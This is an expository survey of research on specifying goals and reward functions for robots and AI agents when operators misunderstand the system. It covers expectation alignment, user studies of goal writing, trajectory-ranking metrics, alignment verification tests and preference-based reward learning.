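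In 13 of the 25 problems, the robot asked nothing because it could bring about everything the operator expected. One of these problems had 69 facts to ask about. The method helped little in Blocksworld, where a robot arm stacks blocks. The five Blocksworld problems had 29 facts to ask about in total, and the robot asked about 26 of them on average, a reduction of roughly 10%. Mechergui and Sreedharan attribute this to the small number of facts in each Blocksworld goal state. In the seven other problems where the robot had to ask, the reduction ranged from 10% to 72%. Much of the method's success comes from cases where the robot can do more than the operator needs, and so doesn't have to find out what the operator needs.

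### Human-sufficient and misspecified rewards

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) extends the idea to reward functions and to actions with uncertain results. A domain model now contains everything about the task except the reward: the states, the actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the discount factor and the starting state. The operator again has one domain model, *D*ᴴ, and the robot has another, *D*ᴿ.

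Mechergui and Sreedharan represent what the operator wants as a set of expectations about which states the robot will visit. Each expectation uses a comparison sign and a number from 0 to 1 to constrain how often the robot is in a group of states, with later visits counting for less. "Never enter this state" means that its frequency equals 0, and "visit this state" means that its frequency is greater than 0. They claim only that this format can express what people expect, not that people think in such numbers.

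The operator also has some idea of how the robot will respond to a reward. The framework represents this by a planning function, which takes a domain model and a reward function and returns the policies that the operator thinks the robot might choose. Two definitions follow:

- A reward function is *human-sufficient* if every policy that the operator thinks the robot might choose would, according to *D*ᴴ, meet all the operator's expectations.
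- A human-sufficient reward function is *misspecified* if at least one policy that is best for the robot, according to *D*ᴿ, violates at least one expectation.

An operator may be mistaken about what the robot can do, which policy it will choose, or whether a given policy meets their expectations, which is hard to judge when it involves probabilities. The definition of "misspecified" applies only to reward functions that have already passed the operator's check. The operator's approval is therefore only as reliable as their model of the robot, and checking again with the same model does not make it more reliable.

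### Two switches

A robot stands in front of two switches. The right switch takes it to a safe end state and the left switch to an unsafe one, and it can no longer act in either state. The operator wants it to reach the safe state but has mixed up the switches and thinks the left one leads there.

In this framework, a reward belongs to an action taken in a state. The end states allow no actions, so the operator chooses only two numbers, the rewards for pressing left and right. If left has the higher reward, the operator predicts that the robot will press left and be safe. The reward function is human-sufficient, but the robot presses left and ends up in the unsafe state. If right has the higher reward, the robot reaches the safe state, but the operator rejects this reward function because they believe it leads to the unsafe one. If the rewards are equal, an operator who trusts the robot to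 press left in a tie might accept them. The reward function is still misspecified, because one of the robot's best policies is to press left, which leads to the unsafe state.

This example proves Theorem 1 of *Expectation Alignment*, which states that for some pairs of domain models and sets of expectations, every human-sufficient reward function is misspecified. The robot only has to press the right-hand switch, but the operator would refuse every reward function that reliably makes it do so.

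Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it makes no sense to speak of a single true reward function that holds in both the operator's model and the robot's. In their view, this rules out methods such as inverse reward design, which try to recover one. They propose that the robot aim to meet the operator's expectations instead, because these carry over between the models. The robot should find a policy that meets all the expectations according to its own model, *D*ᴿ, or recognise that it can't.

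### How far the theorem reaches

The example depends on the operator being able to reward only switch presses. Suppose the operator could instead give 1 for reaching the safe state and 0 for reaching the unsafe one. They would predict that the robot presses left and arrives safely, so the reward function would be human-sufficient. The robot would actually press right and arrive safely, so the reward function would not be misspecified. The operator might be surprised by the choice of switch but would be satisfied with the result.

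The only reason the framework's rewards can't do this is that the end states allow no actions. If the robot could wait in the safe state, the operator could reward it for waiting there. In their experiments, Mechergui and Sreedharan attach rewards only to states, which also removes the problem with the switches.

A more general argument covers tasks in which the robot has to reach one goal state and never enter certain others. Suppose that such a task is possible in both models, and that the robot receives 1 in the goal state, a large penalty in every forbidden state, and 0 elsewhere. A policy that can reach the goal with no risk of entering a forbidden state has a positive expected return, while a policy that never reaches the goal does not. If the number of states and policies is finite, some penalty is large enough to give every policy that risks a forbidden state a negative expected return.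 The best policies under the same reward function are therefore acceptable in both models.

The theorem can hold for rewards on states if the robot must visit one place on the way to another. Suppose the operator wants it to visit a reception desk and then wait in an office. The operator believes that the only way to the office is past the desk, and that the robot could stay at the desk. In fact, it can't stay there, and a back door leads straight to the office in the time it takes to reach the desk. In the operator's model, a reward guarantees that the robot moves on only if a step in the office earns more than a step at the desk. In the robot's model, a reward guarantees that it visits the desk first only if a step at the desk earns more than a step in the office. No pair of rewards meets both conditions, even though the robot could do exactly what the operator wants.

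This conflict disappears if the state records whether the robot has visited the desk, because the operator can then reward being in the office only after that visit. Mechergui and Sreedharan themselves describe states with this kind of memory. The theorem is true, but it depends on what rewards may refer to. Unlike a reward for an outcome, a reward for an action reflects the operator's belief about where the action leads, and it fails if that belief is false. For the same reason, the objection to inverse reward design is weaker when the intended reward concerns outcomes, as it did in the grass and lava example.

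However, people do specify goals in terms of actions. Many designers of reward functions for driving have rewarded overtaking or penalised lane changes. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), a study of how people specify long projects, found something similar in written instructions. Participants gave people open-ended guidance but felt that current AI needs detailed, prescriptive instructions. One participant's specification for a person described success as getting the relevant teams to invest in the work and left the means open. When people think a system needs to be told every step, they write their beliefs about those steps into the goal, which makes it more vulnerable to their mistakes.

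### Outcomes the operator thinks impossible

Rewarding outcomes does not help with an outcome the operator has ruled out. Mechergui and Sreedharan mention a robot that jumps onto the table, which its operator wrongly thinks it can't do. Suppose the robot has to fetch a mug from the far side of the table and loses 1 point of reward for every step. Going round the table takes six steps and going over it takes three. The operator believes the robot has to go round and predicts a return of -6, so the reward function is human-sufficient. The robot instead goes over the table and gets a return of -3.

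A penalty of 10 for being on the table would fix this, since the route over the table would then have a return of -13. But the operator has no reason to include it, because in their model the robot never gets onto the table and the penalty never applies. They predict the same six steps and the same return under both reward functions, so they can't tell which one is adequate by predicting what the robot will do, however carefully they do it.

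This failure differs from the one with the switches, where no reward function satisfied both models. Here, a suitable reward function exists and the operator would accept it, but they would accept the unsuitable one just as readily, and the unsuitable one is shorter. Outcomes the operator thinks are certain, such as the water in the tea, cause the same problem as outcomes they think are impossible.

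### Working back from the reward

*Expectation Alignment* also contains an algorithm that looks for such omissions. It covers expectations about which states the robot must visit and which it must avoid, and assumes that the operator expects the robot to follow an optimal policy.

The robot computes the best policies under the operator's reward function according to *D*ᴴ. It does this rather than simply avoid states with low rewards and seek those with high ones, because people often write a strategy into a reward function, as the participants in the study by Booth and colleagues did, and may say nothing about states they think are certain or impossible. If any of the best policies visits a state, the operator can't have wanted the robot to avoid it, since otherwise the reward function would not have been human-sufficient. Only states that no best policy visits might therefore be forbidden,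 and by the same reasoning, only states that every best policy visits might be required.

The robot then looks for a policy that, according to *D*ᴿ, visits all the possibly required states and avoids all the possibly forbidden ones. If it finds one, it doesn't need to ask the operator anything. If not, the calculation shows which states prevent this, and the robot asks the operator whether it needs to visit or avoid them. Each answer either confirms a requirement or removes it, and the robot searches again.

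The table is a possibly forbidden state because no policy the operator considers best crosses it. The robot therefore walks around it without asking, if it can. The drawback of this caution is that an operator who wouldn't mind a robot on the table never learns that a quicker route was available.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid, in which the simulated operator, for example, did not know about a moving walkway or was wrong about where obstacles were. The average number of questions it asked ranged from 1.4 on some of the smallest grids to about 14 on one with 121 cells, and no average time exceeded four minutes. An earlier method that also asks questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. A modified version of inverse reward design was much faster but violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average.

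That last comparison is lopsided. The modified version skipped the inference that is central to inverse reward design and instead put fixed rewards and penalties on the two groups of states. It also couldn't ask questions, whereas the new algorithm could consult a simulated operator who always answered correctly. The new algorithm committed no violations, but its assumptions guaranteed that result before the experiment was run.

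The method makes two strong assumptions, that the robot knows *D*ᴴ exactly and that the operator works out the best policies in it without error. In an appendix, Mechergui and Sreedharan relax the second assumption and let the operator expect a policy π with probability proportional to exp(β*V*(π)), where *V*(π) is its expected return. A state may then be forbidden if any sufficiently likely policy avoids it, and required if any such policy visits it. This makes both groups larger, so the robot will usually have more to ask about. They did not test this version. They also leave out errors unrelated to the operator's beliefs about the robot, such as bugs in the reward code.

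### When the robot does not know what the operator believes

A robot rarely knows every false belief its operator holds. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, including Sreedharan, 2025) replaces the one known model with a set of candidates.

Tulli and colleagues give the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects to walk across the river and through the city centre. They may want to see the river and the centre, but they don't say so because they think every route goes that way. A guide that knows about the metro would send them underground. Tulli and colleagues call a state a bottleneck if every possible route to the goal passes through it, and they look for unstated subgoals among the bottlenecks of the operator's model.

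Since the robot doesn't know which candidate model is the operator's, it collects the bottlenecks from all of them. It then looks for the largest groups of bottlenecks that it can visit in a single policy, and asks only enough questions to learn whether one of these groups covers everything the operator wants. Tulli and colleagues argue that the robot should first ask about bottlenecks it can't reach at all. If the operator wants one of those, the task is impossible and the robot can stop asking. If not, the robot has ruled out a bottleneck it would have had to ask about anyway.

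On grids of 16 cells, this strategy needed 22% to 41% fewer questions than asking about every bottleneck. On grids of 64 cells, it needed about 3 questions instead of 12 in three of the four environments, but saved none in the fourth. Each configuration had only three trials, and several of the differences on the middle-sized grids were not statistically significant. The operators were again simulated, and Tulli and colleagues leave studies with people to future work.

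A robot with no information about the operator's beliefs could treat every possible model as one the operator might hold. That is safe but not very useful, because for almost any state there is some conceivable model in which every route to the goal passes through it. The robot would then have to treat nearly every state as a possible unstated subgoal. It can limit itself to a few questions only if it already has a good deal of information about what the operator believes.

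An operator's false beliefs also distort other kinds of information they give. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) considers operators who choose between two incomplete runs. Their choice depends partly on how they think each run would continue, so a system that assumes those beliefs are correct can infer a reward function that does not express the operators' goals. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents the human judge's beliefs as a function that assigns, for each observation, a probability to every trajectory that could have produced it. These are beliefs about what the system has done, whereas *D*ᴴ contains beliefs about what it could do.

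### Language models as questioners

Language models might be able to guess an operator's beliefs from ordinary conversation, without a list of candidate models. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested a more modest ability on 500 planning problems. They gave language models both domain models, the stated goal and the operator's plan, and asked for the operator's full goal. The simulated operators wrongly believed that two to four facts already held at the start, and their stated goals omitted one to five facts.

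The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, named the full goal and nothing else in 52% of the problems in one domain, but in only 12% in another. None of the models asked a question unprompted, but this is weak evidence of how they usually behave, since their instructions were to name the goals in a single answer.

Sikes and Sreedharan then told the models to ask questions first, and another language model answered in the operator's place. The success rate of Gemma-4-26B in Blocksworld rose from 13% to 42%, but Qwen's in the Rovers domain fell from 52% to 37%. After asking questions, the models more often added facts that the operator did not want. Qwen did so in 36% of its answers on average, up from 11%. These are open-weight models of moderate size, and Sikes and Sreedharan plan to test commercial ones.

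The stand-in operator also had a list of the true goals and often just read them out, which the operator in the tea example can't do. At other times it gave wrong answers, such as saying that the list of goals in the problem file was exhaustive. A person with false beliefs might well say the same thing sincerely. The scoring was also stricter than the original problem, in which a robot doesn't have to identify the full goal if it can achieve everything the goal might contain.

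### Requests from real users

In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an exploratory study of recorded sessions between real users and coding agents, which are language models that can edit and run software. They judged about 47% of the users' instructions to be incomplete or incorrect for the task. In nearly nine out of ten of these cases, they found evidence linking the flaw to the user's state of mind, such as a limited view of the problem or an unsupported assumption.

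In the main example, a developer sees an error because the programming language Python can't find a package, and asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment. Reinstalling the package does what the developer asked but doesn't fix the error. The developer is wrong about the starting state rather than the agent's abilities, but the false belief shapes the request in the same way.

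The agents noticed the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of the flawed cases. In most of the others, they followed the instruction literally or only asked for clarification. Ruan and colleagues count a question alone as a failure to adapt, although Mechergui and Sreedharan propose a good question as the remedy. The figure may therefore understate how often the agents noticed that something was wrong.

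Ruan and colleagues built a controlled test of 390 scenarios in which a user's request rests on a false belief. Language models wrote the scenarios and another model scored the solutions, though its scores agreed closely with those of human experts on a sample. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was only asked to help the user, its solutions scored 24 out of 100 on average. When it first had to infer what the user believed and use that in its solution, the average rose to 37. Telling it to reason step by step instead raised the average only to 26. On questions of personal preference, however, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly worse when it had to infer the user's beliefs first.

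Additional evidence about the user helped much more than the instruction did. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score reached 68 when it had ten turns of earlier conversation. These conversations were written to contain clues to the user's beliefs, so real ones may help less. The beliefs themselves still seem to matter, because average scores fell when Ruan and colleagues gave the models descriptions of other users' beliefs.

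Real operators may not have a definite model of the system for the system to infer. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports that users generally did not know what to expect when they prompted an agent, and formed their ideas of it from the results. One participant thought the agent would need source material to make a set of slides, then found that it did the research itself. In the formal work, *D*ᴴ stays fixed while the robot asks its questions, but users like this one gradually came to see the agent less as a tool that needs close direction and more as an assistant.

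## How well operators can write, predict and test a goal

The operators in Mechergui and Sreedharan's experiments were programs, so the results do not show how often a person writes a wrong goal. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) studied 30 people recruited online, 21 of whom had never taken an AI course. Fifteen wrote specifications, and the other fifteen read specifications and predicted what a robot would do.

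### Writing a goal for a known behaviour

Each person worked on three tasks: a robot carries a suitcase from one place to another, an arm stacks blocks, and a self-driving car transports a passenger without running out of battery. Each task had six or seven facts, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and four or five actions, including one that ended the task. The result of every action was certain.

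The writers watched a video of the robot's behaviour and then specified it in two ways, as a goal and as a reward function. A goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end. A reward function was a table of scores for combinations of a fact and an action, for instance 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding the suitcase. Rani and colleagues compared each goal with the correct list. For each reward function, they computed the behaviour that would score highest and compared it with the video.

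Only 8 of the 45 goals (18%) were correct, compared with 21 of the 45 reward functions (47%). The researchers had expected people to do better with goals.

The most common mistake was to include a fact in the goal that was true for only part of the video. If the robot picks up the suitcase, carries it and puts it down, it is no longer holding the suitcase at the end, so a goal that requires it to be holding the suitcase and to have delivered it is impossible to achieve. People who made this mistake had described the procedure instead of the result. A reward function can include steps of a procedure more easily, because it can give points for picking up the suitcase as well as for delivering it.

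The study's table of results contradicts this account. It labels all 37 wrong goals as subsets of the right list, meaning that the writers left facts out. According to the text, 75% of the wrong goals contained incorrect facts and "0.027%" left some out. One in 37 is 0.027, so the percentage sign is probably a mistake and only one goal was incomplete. The text also explains why Rani and colleagues ran their first follow-up, so the table's label is more likely to be wrong than the text.

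In that follow-up, the videos marked each fact as it became false. In a second follow-up, people specified only the suitcase task and gave scores only to facts, not actions.

| Version | People | Correct goals | Correct reward functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 8 of 45 | 21 of 45 |
| Videos mark facts that become false | 5 | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Suitcase task only, scores for facts alone | 15 | 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

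The gap disappeared in both follow-ups. The marked videos suggest that many people in the main study had lost track of the facts or had not understood that a goal describes only the end, though five people are too few to say how large the effect is. The other follow-up is harder to interpret. Rani and colleagues conclude that the actions had helped people write rewards, but people wrote correct reward functions more often without actions (67%) than with them (47%). Goals improved even more, although the change Rani and colleagues describe concerned only the rewards. The suitcase task may simply have been easier than the other two.

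The scoring was also more lenient towards reward functions than towards goals. A reward function counted as correct if the behaviour in the video was one of several best behaviours, and four of the 21 correct reward functions passed this way. A reward of 0 for everything makes every behaviour equally good, so by the study's definition it is correct for any video. An incomplete goal counted as wrong. Without those four, 17 of 45 reward functions (38%) were correct, still about twice the share of goals, so the scoring explains only part of the gap.

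The writers preferred goals to reward functions. In the main study, 87% found goals easier, and writing one took 82 seconds on average, compared with 149 for a reward function. They rated their own performance at 14.2 out of 20 for goals and 10.2 for reward functions. Rani and colleagues do not state which end of that scale means success, but the writers' other answers fit much better if it is the high end. If so, the writers felt more successful with goals, even though 82% of their attempts at goals were wrong.

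The video showed these people what they wanted, so they did not have to work it out. They also had only six or seven facts to consider, and people can hardly overlook something they take for granted, like the water in the tea, when it is on such a short list. So although only one goal was incomplete, this is weak evidence of how often operators leave things out.

### Predicting what a goal leads to

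The other 15 people read correct specifications and chose which of three videos matched each one. They were right for 42 of 45 goals (93%) and 41 of 45 reward functions (91%), compared with about 33% expected from guessing. The time they took and the mental demand they reported did not differ significantly between the two formats. They reported slightly more effort for reward functions (6.8 out of 20, against 5.8 for goals), and most again found goals easier.

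An operator who checks a goal before handing it over has a harder job than the study's participants, because nobody shows the operator three candidate behaviours, and the behaviour they most need to foresee is one they have not thought of. Each specification in the study also matched exactly one of the videos, so participants never had to notice that a specification allowed a good behaviour and a bad one equally. The high scores show that people can match a specification to a behaviour in front of them when they know how the robot's world works, but a human-sufficient reward function can still fail when people lack that knowledge.

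Prediction also gets harder when outcomes are partly random and small rewards add up over a long run. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* describes a study in which 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning chose which of two reward functions would make an agent do better in the grid of food and water that Booth and colleagues had used. When they saw only the reward functions and some ranked example runs, they chose correctly 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than chance. One said that "it is very hard to just look at the reward function and guess".

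### Ranking trajectories

The remedy proposed in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* is to let people judge trajectories and leave the arithmetic to a program. A person ranks a set of trajectories from best to worst. The program ranks the same trajectories by their return and compares the two orders. The result, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, is a version of Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings:

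σ = (*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *X*)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*))

*P* is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and *Q* is the number they put in opposite orders. *X* is the number of pairs tied only by return, and *Y* is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 if the two rankings agree on every pair and -1 if they disagree on every pair.

Knox's car has four options: success (a return of 10), standing idle (0), a crash (-50) and the gamble with a 10% chance of a crash (4 on average). Their order by return is success, gamble, idle, crash. A passenger would probably rank them success, idle, gamble, crash. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree only on idle and gamble, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

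A designer can use the coefficient to guide a correction. If the designer lowers the return of a crash to -90, the gamble has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0 and ties with standing idle. The coefficient is then 5/√(6 × 5), or about 0.91. At -100, the gamble's expected return falls to -1, the two orders agree, and the coefficient is 1.

However, the coefficient counts reversed pairs without regard to their consequences. Suppose a crash has a return of -100, but the designer gives standing idle a return of 20 instead of 0. The only reversed pair is now success and idle, so the score is again 0.67. A car following these returns would stay parked, whereas the earlier car with the same score would set off with a one-in-ten risk of a crash.

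When the runs being compared start in the same state, the score does not change under a common kind of reward shaping, in which a designer assigns a number Φ to every state and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′. Over a run that never ends, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting state, because each later Φ is added once and subtracted once with the same discount. Shaping therefore shifts the returns of two runs from the same state by the same amount and keeps their order, but it may change the order of runs from different states. A designer who uses this shaping should compare only runs with the same starting state.

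### Designers who see the score

When the 11 people in the food and water study saw the coefficient for each reward function, they chose the better function 93% of the time, compared with 65% without it. They reached 95% when they also saw a chart of the two rankings. The researchers had ranked the 12 trajectories by the task's true measure, the number of steps without hunger, rather than by human judgment, but told participants that the ranking came from an expert. The result shows that designers can use the coefficient once somebody has a reliable ranking, but the study did not test whether an operator can produce one.

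*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a human judge, one author who watched 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to land between two flags, and picked the better clip in each pair. Eleven other people with a master's degree or doctorate and experience in reinforcement learning then tried to match the judge's preferences by adjusting the weights of eight given features. All eleven could watch 15 of the pairs and see the return of each run under their current weights, and six also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient.

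The researchers trained agents on each person's final reward function. The agents landed on the target in an average of 63% of attempts when the person had the coefficient, and 20% when the person did not. The difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.042), but the groups are very small. For the five people without the coefficient, the mean success rate and its standard error are both 0.20, which is possible only if agents succeeded almost every time with one reward function and almost never with the other four.

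The score helped by adding up information that the people without it also had, since they saw the returns for each pair and could have counted the agreements themselves. The work was laborious either way, averaging 44 adjustments with the score and 50 without it. Even with the score, the results fell well short of those from the simulator's standard reward function, under which agents landed on the target every time.

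In both studies, participants tried to match somebody else's preferences, as a designer working for an operator would. Under this arrangement, the operator makes only the judgements that people find easiest, such as which of two landings is better. The outcome also depends on which landings the operator sees.

### Trajectories that nobody ranked

Knox's car had a perfect score of 1 once a crash had a return of -100. A drive that crashes one time in twenty would have an expected return of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, which ranks it above standing idle, although a passenger would surely refuse it. The score stays at 1 until somebody thinks to include this drive. If the passenger ranks it together with the other four, one of the ten pairs is in the wrong order and the score falls to 0.8.

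The gap can be wider when an unseen trajectory contains something absent from all the ranked ones. Suppose an operator ranks ten ways of fetching a mug, and the robot stays on the floor in all of them. Each run gets the same return whether being on the table carries a penalty of 10 or a bonus of 10, so a perfect score gives no information about a run that crosses the table.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* warns of this and recommends a varied sample, for example runs by agents partly trained on different reward functions. In the food and water task, scores from 12 such trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200. This suggests that a small varied sample can be enough in a small grid with four kinds of state to reward, but it is weaker evidence for a setting as complex as a kitchen.

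A great advantage of a varied sample over prediction is that the operator does not need a correct model of what the robot can do. An operator who believes the robot cannot get onto the table will never imagine it there, but if one of the partly trained agents climbs up, the operator can watch the clip and rank it last. Whoever collects the clips has to make sure they include the surprising behaviour.

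A good result in one setting may also fail to carry over to another that looks similar. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) study a behaviour-based measure, which expresses the value a user assigns to the robot's chosen route as a share of the value of the user's favourite route. In their example, a user cares equally about a short path and a smooth one, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. One estimate gives the two features weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and a second reverses them. For one destination, the first estimate's route achieves 98% of the best value and the second's achieves 92%. For another destination, the second estimate produces the user's favourite route, while the first achieves 95%.

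These differences are small, but Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that there is no general limit to them. Even a share just below 100% in the training setting does not guarantee a minimum above 0 in other settings. They also drew random weights and problems for three robot tasks. The average correlation between training and test results was 0.80 for a robot arm serving drinks, but only 0.44 for a mobile robot and 0.48 for a driving simulation. No real users took part, and the weights were random rather than learned, so these figures describe the tasks more than any particular learning method.

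### A known reward in place of a person

Researchers also use the coefficient to evaluate their algorithms, often without any human judge. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) have language models list features for a reward function, such as the share of a population in critical condition during a pandemic. Their method then learns the features' weights from choices between imagined runs, which consist only of a total for each feature. The researchers generated some of the choices from a reward function they had fixed in advance, and had a language model make others from a written description of the objectives.

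The evaluation measures how closely the learned reward function and the fixed one agree when ranking 500 trajectories. This is a sensible way to check an algorithm against a known answer, and high agreement shows that the algorithm recovered the fixed reward function. But the rankings come from a program that adds up rewards, so they are free of the errors people make when they are tired, change their minds or misunderstand what happened in a run. The evaluation therefore doesn't test whether a person could have ranked the same lockdown policies or made the choices from which the algorithm learned.

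In one of their comparisons, a language model that received an extremely detailed description of the intended reward often wrote a reward function no better aligned than one it wrote without any description. An operator who can describe a goal in words may therefore still need a way to check the numbers that a language model derives from that description.

### A driving test for robots

An operator who has seen only a few trajectories needs some further assumption to judge what happens in the rest. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) show in *Value Alignment Verification* that, under strong assumptions, a short list of questions can certify that a robot's values match a human's across a whole environment. They compare the list to a driving test because the same questions work for any robot.

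In the proof, a robot is aligned with a person if its policy has the highest possible expected return under the person's reward function from every starting state. A looser definition allows a shortfall of up to ε. The proof assumes that the robot's and the person's reward functions are weighted sums of the same features, and that the robot is rational, meaning it always chooses an action that is best under its own reward function.

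A small example shows how the questions work. Suppose the only features are steps and cells of water. The person's reward function gives -1 per step and -50 per cell of water, while the robot's gives −*u* per step and −*v* per cell of water, with *u* and *v* unknown. The robot's only choices are between dry routes of different lengths and between a dry route and a shortcut through one cell of water. The best shortcut saves four steps, and the person would take none of them. The tester asks the robot two things:

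- Does it prefer a dry route of six steps to a dry route of eight?
- Does it prefer a dry route of ten steps to a route of six steps with one cell of water?

If the robot answers yes to both questions, *u* is greater than 0 and *v* is greater than 4*u*. These two answers determine every choice on this map. For example, a question about a shortcut that saves two steps is unnecessary, because *v* is also greater than 2*u*.

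In general, the tester's program goes through every state *s*, every action *a* that is best there for the person, and every action *b* that is worse. Each combination produces a condition on the robot's weights *w*′:

*w*′ · (Φ(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*, *b*)) > 0

Φ(*s*, *a*) now stands for a list of the features the robot can expect to collect, with later ones discounted, if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows the person's best policy. The program discards every condition that follows from the others and turns the rest into questions. In one of Brown and colleagues' grids, with a green target worth 50, white cells worth -1 and water worth -50, two questions were enough. The first was whether the robot would rather reach the target than visit more white cells, and the second was whether it would rather cross white cells than water.

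The robot can pass the test without having the person's weights. With *u* = 1 and *v* = 10, it passes in the small example, although water matters five times as much to the person. On another map, where crossing one cell of water saves 20 steps, this robot would cross it and the person would go around. The certificate is valid only for the environment the tester wrote the questions for. Brown and colleagues prove that two tests can cover every environment with the same states and reward function, but the tester must be able to build special environments and see the robot's entire policy in each.

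The proof depends mainly on the assumption that the robot's reward function uses the same features as the person's. If the robot's reward function also contained a bonus for being on a table, no question about steps and water would reveal it. Brown and colleagues reply that features can be very complex, that robots can learn to notice when their features do not explain what a person tells them, and that an approximate match may still produce a useful test. Their proof also requires the robot's answers and actions to come from the same reward function.

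An operator who cannot write down weights cannot generate these questions directly. Brown and colleagues therefore used a program that asks the operator to compare trajectories and builds an approximate test from the answers. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, the best tests classified every reward function correctly. One of them used only six questions, selected from 100 that the simulated person had answered. In a pilot with answers from real people, the test was 72% accurate. Brown and colleagues describe the pilot only briefly and leave a full human study to future work, so the reason for the lower accuracy is unclear.

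### When only behaviour is visible

Often the tester cannot query a system's preferences and can only observe what it does in a given situation. Brown and colleagues show that exact certification is then impossible, even if the robot is rational. A robot that takes the right action once may have a reward function that rates a bad action just as highly, so it may take the bad one next time. If its reward is 0 everywhere, all actions are equally good under it, and the robot could pass a test of any length by luck. A reward of 0 everywhere would also have counted as correct in the study by Rani and colleagues, because the behaviour in the video was among the best under it.

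The tester can still choose informative situations. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of doing this on random grids. The first tests states where the best action is much better than the average action, such as cells at the water's edge, but it asks about many similar states. The second tests the states along a few trajectories that a program selected because they reveal a lot about a reward function, and it made almost no errors. The third tests only the states that produced the conditions the program could not discard. It takes fewer questions but passes more misaligned robots than the second method. The test with preference questions made no errors.

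All three methods need the person's reward function to decide which states to test and which actions are right, so an operator who has only an intuitive sense of the goal cannot use them without changes. An operator who only watches a system work doesn't choose the situations it faces, and may wait a long time for an informative one.

### Asking for the reasons behind a reward

Another kind of test makes the system reveal its reward function bit by bit. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) presents one such method, REVEALE, for reward functions learned from people's comparisons of trajectories. It targets situations that those trajectories did not contain.

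In one example, a self-driving car learns from drives in which the driver always stops for people walking dogs and no dog ever appears alone. A reward for stopping for pedestrians and a reward for stopping for pedestrians or dogs fit these drives equally well. More drives from the same neighbourhood would not distinguish the two rewards if dogs there never go out alone.

The tester picks a situation from the data, such as a person with a dog, and asks the system to explain its reward there. The system gives the reward and how much each feature influenced it. If "dog" has almost no influence, the tester can infer that the car may not stop for a dog alone, even though neither the tester nor the system has seen that situation. The tester then rejects the explanation, and the system presents one from another reward function that fits the data. The tester chooses the better of the two, the system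 updates its estimate, and the test starts again.

How much the tester learns depends on the form of the explanation. For a reward that is a weighted sum, the gradient is the list of weights and shows whether each feature counts for or against, while a saliency map shows only how strongly each feature counts. In the task with dogs, the average reward was -2.0 with gradients, which is nearly the best possible, -4.2 without any explanations, and -15.6 with saliency maps. Feedback on the saliency maps led to worse results than no feedback because approving a large influence for "dog" does not specify whether the system should stop for dogs or drive at them.

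Mahmud and colleagues prove that a single correct gradient from the tester removes all doubt about a reward function that is a weighted sum. This is not very helpful, because a tester who can supply that gradient has written down the entire reward function. The tester needs to know less to choose between two explanations. If the explanations are random, each choice halves the remaining possibilities on average, so seven choices would eliminate about 99% of them. The experiments, run in five simulated domains, used 64 choices for weighted sums and 256 for more complex rewards. The researchers report no trial with people, so it remains unknown how well an operator can judge a list of influences.

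An explanation also covers only features that the system represents. If the car has no feature for dogs, the explanation will omit them, and the tester has to notice the omission. An operator can miss a problem even when the feature is listed. For the robot that fetches a mug, the explanation would list the table with an influence of 0, and an operator who believes the robot cannot get onto the table would have no reason to object.

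## What feedback reveals when the operator sees everything

An operator who cannot judge a list of influences may still be able to say which of two runs they prefer. A program can infer a reward function that explains many such choices, so neither the operator nor the designer has to write one. The operator then supplies evidence about the goal instead of checking a finished version of it. This evidence is best when the operator sees every state and action.

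### From choices to a reward function

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an overview of the field, divides the procedure into three repeating processes. The agent produces trajectories with its current policy, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm keeps improving. A program selects pairs of segments from these trajectories, and a person picks the better segment in each pair. The program then adjusts the reward function to fit the person's choices, and the agent continues training on the new rewards. Lang, Foote and colleagues note in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) that companies use variants of this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, for language models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

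To fit rewards to choices, the program needs a rule for how choices depend on rewards. The usual rule assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they pick the better trajectory more often the larger its advantage, but not always. If *G*(*A*) and *G*(*B*) are the returns of two trajectories, then

*P*(person picks *A* over *B*) = σ(β(*G*(*A*) − *G*(*B*))), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*))

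β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose between trajectories at random, and at a very high β they almost always pick the better one.

On Knox's grid, with a reward of -1 per step, a four-step run has a return of -4 and a five-step run has a return of -5. With β = 1, the person picks the shorter run with probability σ(1), or about 73%. If the longer run takes nine steps instead, the difference in return is 5 and the probability rises to 99.3%. A less reliable person, with β = 0.2, would pick the four-step run over the nine-step run only 73% of the time.

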